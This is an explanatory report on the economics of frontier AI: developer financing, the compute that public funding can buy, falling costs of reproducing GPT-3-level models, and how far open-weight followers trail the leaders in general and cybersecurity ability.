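Events since 2023 only weakly support the hope for easier coordination. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow its development unless the whole industry does. The company also says that using AI to improve AI is necessary to keep up with its rivals. A handful of developers can still race each other, with none willing to slow down first, and competition law may discourage them from agreeing to slow down together.

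Financing adds to this pressure. A developer that owes $70.7 billion within a year, most of it regardless of use, can't pause for long without finding the money elsewhere. Amodei's reserves would cover a delay of some months, but a company with less cash would have to keep releasing products.

Going public has made Anthropic's spending easier to oversee. Outsiders learned more about it from a few weeks of filings than from years of press reports. But the filings don't disclose how much computation each model took, and buying shares gives investors little control. The founders hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the general vote, and a trust whose members have no financial stake chooses most of the directors. Having few developers helps a regulator only if it has the legal power to see what they are doing; otherwise, concentration mostly benefits the companies.

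### What public money can buy

In 2022, about €3 million of computing time on a French public supercomputer was enough to train BLOOM, a model the size of GPT-3. Matching the current frontier would cost far more. The largest known AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. That is about $50,000 per H100 equivalent, including the building.

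At that price, $1 billion buys the equivalent of 20,000 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, they would perform

20,000 × 8.64 million seconds × 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s ≈ 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP,

about three times as much as GPT-4 took and one-seventh as much as Grok 4. The government would still have the chips afterwards.

Renting would allow a larger run, but the renter would own no hardware afterward. If the 30 percent price rise brought an H100-hour from $2 to $2.60, $1 billion would buy 385 million chip-hours, or about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 4's total. But spending it all on one run would leave no money for experiments. At the three companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs took about 10 to 23 percent of spending on research computing. With the same split, the final run would use about two and a half to six times as much compute as GPT-4's.

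Actual public programs are mostly smaller than this or spread their resources over many users. In 2023, the task force that planned the US National AI Research Resource, a shared facility for academics, recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. Anthropic spent that much on computing every 24 days in the third quarter of 2026. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer, which opened in Bristol in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each about as fast as an H100. By the same calculation, it could match GPT-4's training computation in a little over 100 days, but other researchers couldn't use it during that time.

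In February 2025 the European Commission proposed raising €20 billion in public and private money for several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Even if those chips were only as fast as H100s, one site could perform 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about 70 percent of the compute used to train Grok 4. A public developer with a whole site to itself could therefore train a model close to the scale of the 2025 frontier, though the leading companies' clusters will have grown again by the time such a site opens.

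Public money supports much more research when researchers don't try to match the frontier. Besiroglu and colleagues recommend national computing facilities that give priority to interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers), safety and security. Researchers can do much of that work on existing open-weight models. Public facilities can also easily handle some training experiments. For example, the Olmo 3 developers' search for a learning rate took 36,864 chip-hours, which Isambard-AI could supply in about seven hours.

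## How later developers reach the same capability for less

At rental prices, GPT-3's final training run cost about $5 million in 2020. Two years later, a developer could have trained a model of the same quality for about $300,000, because later developers get more for each dollar. Frontier models still get more expensive because their developers keep using more computation. By 2022, OpenAI had put about $78 million of computing into GPT-4.

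### Where the savings come from

Part of the saving comes from better chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the computing speed per dollar of AI chips doubled about every two years from 2006 to 2021. Better algorithms also reduce the computation a model needs. In image recognition, the computation required for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022.

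Over four years at those rates, chips would cut the cost by a factor of 4 and algorithms by a factor of 40, or 160 together. The actual fall was somewhat larger. Training a program to classify images with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Later developers also learn from what others publish. In March 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, which implied that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. A study from later that year, on how GPT-3-like models spread, used these laws to estimate what it would take to match GPT-3. A model with 15 billion parameters would do, if it trained on about a trillion tokens:

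6 × 15 billion × 1 trillion = 9 × 10^22 FLOP.

That is less than a third of GPT-3's computation. Free software also helped. The developers of OPT-175B and BLOOM both used Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, which split the training of a large model across many chips.

Later developers can also save money through distillation, in which they have a strong model answer many questions and then train a weaker one to reproduce the answers. The weaker model learns from finished solutions instead of finding them by trial and error. DeepSeek used a model from its own R1 series to improve V3 this way, and a later developer can do the same with a competitor's model if it can get access.

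Vicuna-13B is an early, inexpensive example. Its developers further trained a small Meta model on people's conversations with ChatGPT. In May 2023 it was the best open-weight model on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. According to Stanford HAI, it trailed GPT-4 by 174 points, which means that GPT-4 would have won about 73 percent of their contests. Developers trying to catch up today also pretrain on a large scale, and few disclose where all their training text came from, so outsiders can't tell how much of their progress comes from distillation, or training on another model's outputs.

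### GPT-3's capability in 2020, 2022 and 2026

The next table estimates the rental cost of one final run that produces a model as good as GPT-3:

| Year and method | Computation (FLOP) | Speed per chip (FLOP/s) | Chip-hours | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, as OpenAI did it, on V100s | 3.14 × 10^23 | 24.6 trillion | 3.5 million | $1.50 | $5.3 million |
| 2022, smaller model on A100s | 9 × 10^22 | 125 trillion | 200,000 | $1.50 | $300,000 |
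| 2026, same smaller model on H100s | 9 × 10^22 | 400 trillion | 62,500 | $2.60 | $160,000 |
| 2026, with four years of better algorithms | 2.2 × 10^21 | 400 trillion | 1,550 | $2.60 | $4,000 |

The 2020 row uses OpenAI's measured chip speed and Li's rental price. The 2022 row assumes the 15-billion-parameter model, 40 percent utilization and the price large buyers reported for A100s. The 2026 rows also assume 40 percent utilization, with 16-bit numbers, and a rental price of $2 that has risen by 30 percent. The last row also assumes that language algorithms have improved since 2022 as fast as image algorithms did in the decade before.

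From 2020 to 2022, the cost of matching GPT-3 fell nearly 18-fold, because each chip did five times as much work for the same hourly price and the model needed about 3.5 times less computation. Pilz and colleagues report that the company Mosaic said in 2022 that it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price. That would be about $460,000, which supports the estimate for 2022.

The cost of using the same method has fallen by only about half since 2022. In this calculation, an H100 does 3.2 times as much work as an A100 but costs 1.7 times as much per hour.

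The $4,000 figure is much less certain, because nobody knows whether language models followed the trend for images. In an informal analysis of language models' benchmark scores, costs fell 16- to 26-fold a year at some levels of capability. Four years at even the lower rate would cut the cost to about $5, which isn't believable. Few developers would pay any of these amounts today, though, because they can download a better model for free.

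### Who reproduced GPT-3

The 2022 study found 13 GPT-3-like models that had appeared by September of that year. DeepMind was probably the first to produce a better model than GPT-3. It had Gopher about seven months after GPT-3 became public, but didn't publish it until December 2021. Google, which had at least as good a supply of chips, took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3 with PaLM. The study's author thinks this was because Google had been paying less attention to large language models.

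Only two groups clearly set out to copy GPT-3. Meta succeeded with OPT-175B, which it published about 23 months after OpenAI's paper. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, had to settle for a model with 20 billion parameters and less than a third of GPT-3's training computation.

Almost no one built a GPT-3-like model without a large company's backing. The author was 85 percent confident that every publicly known model of this kind came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a collaboration that included such a company. BLOOM, for example, used publicly funded computing time but also relied on the company Hugging Face.

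Money and skill could partly replace each other. The study estimates what a team would have needed to match GPT-3 by May 2022, counting the computing for preliminary work as well as the final run:

| Total computing budget | 90% range | Team required |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $0.5–5 million | A leading AI laboratory that has already trained a very similar model |
| $10 million | $3–30 million | Four people with two years' combined full-time experience of billion-parameter language models |

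In the study's simple model, an experienced team gets higher utilization, spends less on trial runs and pays less for each FLOP. About 40 percent of a typical core team worked on infrastructure, meaning the software and hardware that keep a run going. The author was only 70 percent confident that the two budgets were roughly right, and neither closely matches an actual project. The author estimates that the final run of OPT-175B cost $1.7 million. Meta's team said the whole project took about twice the computation of its largest run, which implies a total of around $3.4 million, between the two budgets.

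The author concluded that access to computing power was, and would remain, the largest obstacle to copying such models. That was a reasonable conclusion about the people who tried in those two years. It also implied that later models would be at least as hard to copy as GPT-3, which has proved less accurate.

### Why OPT-175B's training was so much cheaper

According to the 2022 study, OPT-175B's final run cost $1.7 million, about a seventh of the $12 million for GPT-3's. Most of the difference came from replacing V100s with A100s, which have 2.5 times the peak speed and which Google's cloud service rented out at a similar price. Meta also used 47 percent of each chip's peak speed, compared with about 20 percent for GPT-3. Together these differences made each chip six times as fast in practice.

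The author also mentioned the A100's larger memory, which lets a developer fit the model on fewer chips. This probably shouldn't count as a separate saving, because using twice as many chips for half as long takes the same number of chip-hours, and any time lost to communication between chips already lowers utilization.

Meta lost some of the advantage by recomputing intermediate results to save memory, which raised the operation count by more than a third. OPT-175B therefore took about 790,000 chip-hours, and GPT-3 took 4.5 times as many. The rest of the sevenfold saving comes from a lower price per chip-hour. Dividing the study's total costs by these chip-hours gives $3.40 an hour for the older V100 and $2.20 for the A100.

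The $12 million figure is also well above other estimates for GPT-3, and its range runs from $5 million to $33 million. If GPT-3 cost $4.3 million, as Stanford HAI estimates, and OPT-175B cost $1.5 million, as Cottier and colleagues estimate, the saving is only about threefold. Later developers certainly paid less, but estimates of how much less depend heavily on the figure used for GPT-3.

### Why the leaders may keep their lead

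Pilz and colleagues describe the relation between money and performance in two steps. Hardware turns an investment, i, into an amount of computation, and algorithms turn that computation into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

When chips or algorithms improve, the same performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The researchers call this the access effect. The improvement also lets each developer achieve more with the same budget, which they call the performance effect. They took both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to the amount of data a model needs.

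Suppose one developer spends $100 million on a model and another spends $10 million. If training then becomes ten times as efficient, the smaller developer can match the larger one's original model for $10 million. But the larger developer can spend another $100 million on a model that would previously have cost $1 billion, so the smaller one is still behind.

How far behind depends on how quickly efficiency improves. If both developers keep their budgets constant and benefit equally, the lag is

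ln(ratio of budgets) ÷ ln(yearly gain in efficiency).

If chips improve 1.49-fold a year and better algorithms halve the computation needed every nine months, the combined gain is about 3.75-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would then be about 21 months behind. The lag would be longer if the leader kept increasing its budget, as leading developers have done, or kept its best methods secret.

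Pilz and colleagues also explain when to expect followers to catch up. On some tasks, models can become so good that further improvement is no longer useful. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task gains almost nothing. Rapidly diminishing returns to computation would also help followers catch up. Even if they did, the leader might keep its customers because its model is part of software they already use. A small advantage can also still be worth a lot in trading or in court, where the aim is to beat an opponent.

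The argument has many exceptions, but it can still be tested, because it predicts that the largest spenders reach new capabilities first. It would be refuted if developers with small budgets repeatedly got there first, or if the lag disappeared on tasks where the leaders were still improving. Followers catching up on a task where the leaders are already near the maximum score would not refute it, because the argument predicts that too.

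### How much computation followers now use

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. These are Epoch AI's scores and computation estimates for five models:

| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
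| DeepSeek-V3.2 (DeepSeek) | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.2 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 20 points higher than GPT-4 using a fifth of the computation. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored within two points of it using about an eleventh of the computation. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4 using about 1/86 of the computation, though the difference in scores is well within the error ranges.

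This is much faster than general progress in algorithms can explain. If the required computation halved every nine months, an elevenfold saving would take more than two and a half years. Some of the gap could be measurement error, since Epoch AI grades its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. Followers may also have trained with benchmarks in mind, which would inflate their scores. But distillation and published methods probably explain part of the gap, and they help followers more than leaders. If a follower learned from a leader's model, the follower's total doesn't include the computation used to train that model.

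Pilz and colleagues expected unequal gains in efficiency to favor the leaders, who have more researchers and their own hardware. These scores suggest that followers have gained more in training efficiency than Pilz and colleagues expected, though the scores don't show a follower reaching a new level of capability first.

### Whether the lag is growing or shrinking

On Arena, the leaders are only narrowly ahead. Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek-R1 came within 5 points of the best American model in February 2025. By March 2026 the best American model, Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese model by 39 points, or 2.7 percent.

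The percentage is hard to interpret because Arena's scores have no natural zero. A 39-point lead means winning about 56 percent of votes. The leading closed model, one whose developer keeps the parameters private, was 7 points ahead of the best open-weight model in August 2024 and 49 points ahead in March 2026. Those leads correspond to expected vote shares of 51 and 57 percent.

Arena may also make followers look closer than they are. Many people ask questions that several models can answer well, which is the kind of ceiling that Pilz and colleagues describe. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that developers can adapt their models to the site. Harder tests give a lag in months, counted back to when closed models had the same ability:

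| Ability | Open-weight models | Lag behind closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Leading models up to October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | Leading models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cybersecurity | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |

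The first two cybersecurity figures come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. AISI also had models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. It estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

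CAISI, the American government's counterpart, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

The October figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, in which Barry assessed a newer model, GLM-5.3, with Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so the change from 4–7 months to 6–7 doesn't show that the lag grew between July and October. AISI's comparison with 2025 suggests that the lag had shrunk by the summer, but AISI warned that its result didn't predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump two closed models had made in April 2026.

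In general ability, the gap has instead widened slightly, from three months to four, or from about 7 index points to 8. A change that small could easily reverse with the next release. Four months may also be too short an estimate. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points take nearly seven months. The frontier moves in jumps, however, so the gap in months need not match the gap in points.

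The lag has clearly shrunk from the 23 months that Meta needed to copy GPT-3. Matching a benchmark score is easier than reproducing a whole model, but that can't explain all of such a large difference. The lag has shown no clear trend since 2025, and most measurements fall between three and seven months. A lag of the same length now leaves a follower more than twice as far behind in ability as it did with models without reasoning training, which advanced by only 6 points a year.

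### A lower price of use is not a lower training cost

The cost of using a model with a given ability has fallen even faster. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question with an OpenAI reasoning model. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

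The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors offer it too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies whose estimates of the yearly fall range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the test and the level of performance.

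None of these figures measures the cost of training a model. A company can lower its price by running the model on better chips, accepting a smaller profit or selling at a loss. It can also spend more on training to make the model cheaper to run. A model with half as many parameters needs about half as much arithmetic for each token it generates. But it has to train on much more text to match the larger model, and beyond a certain point that makes its training more expensive.

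Developers have been doing this deliberately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent models were trained on 20 times as much data per parameter as DeepMind's 2022 scaling laws recommend for the best use of a training budget. The price of use can therefore fall 13-fold while the cost of training falls much less, or even rises. In the science test example, OpenAI also undercut its own earlier model, so the price cut is not evidence of what a follower could have trained.

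### What a follower can do without a frontier budget

Training Kimi K2.5 would take an estimated 4 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization, or about $8 million at $2 an hour, though Moonshot's actual cost could be quite different. If the final run accounted for 10 to 23 percent of Moonshot's research computing, as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, the total would be roughly $35 million to $80 million, excluding staff costs. A well-funded startup can raise that much, but a university department can't.

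For a few tens of millions of dollars, a skilled team can probably train a model about as good as the best models of half a year earlier. It can also offer the model cheaply. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI calculated that tasks Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both always solved cost $12.50 each with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek, though actual costs may differ.

People with much less money, including those with bad intentions, can use the result. The best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at about $1,000 each, before users received the update. High training costs at the frontier give defenders some months to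 prepare before a dangerous ability becomes widely available.

No model in these comparisons took the lead in general ability or cybersecurity using only a small fraction of the leaders' computation. Later developers also rely on the leaders to keep publishing methods, selling access or releasing models they can learn from. If a leader kept its best model private, later developers would lose much of that help, and a lag measured from public releases would not account for the private model.

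Later developers also need chips to serve customers and run experiments, even if their final training runs are cheap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A Chinese developer with only the Huawei site could train many models the size of Kimi K2.5, but could try far fewer ideas at once than a developer with all of Colossus 2.
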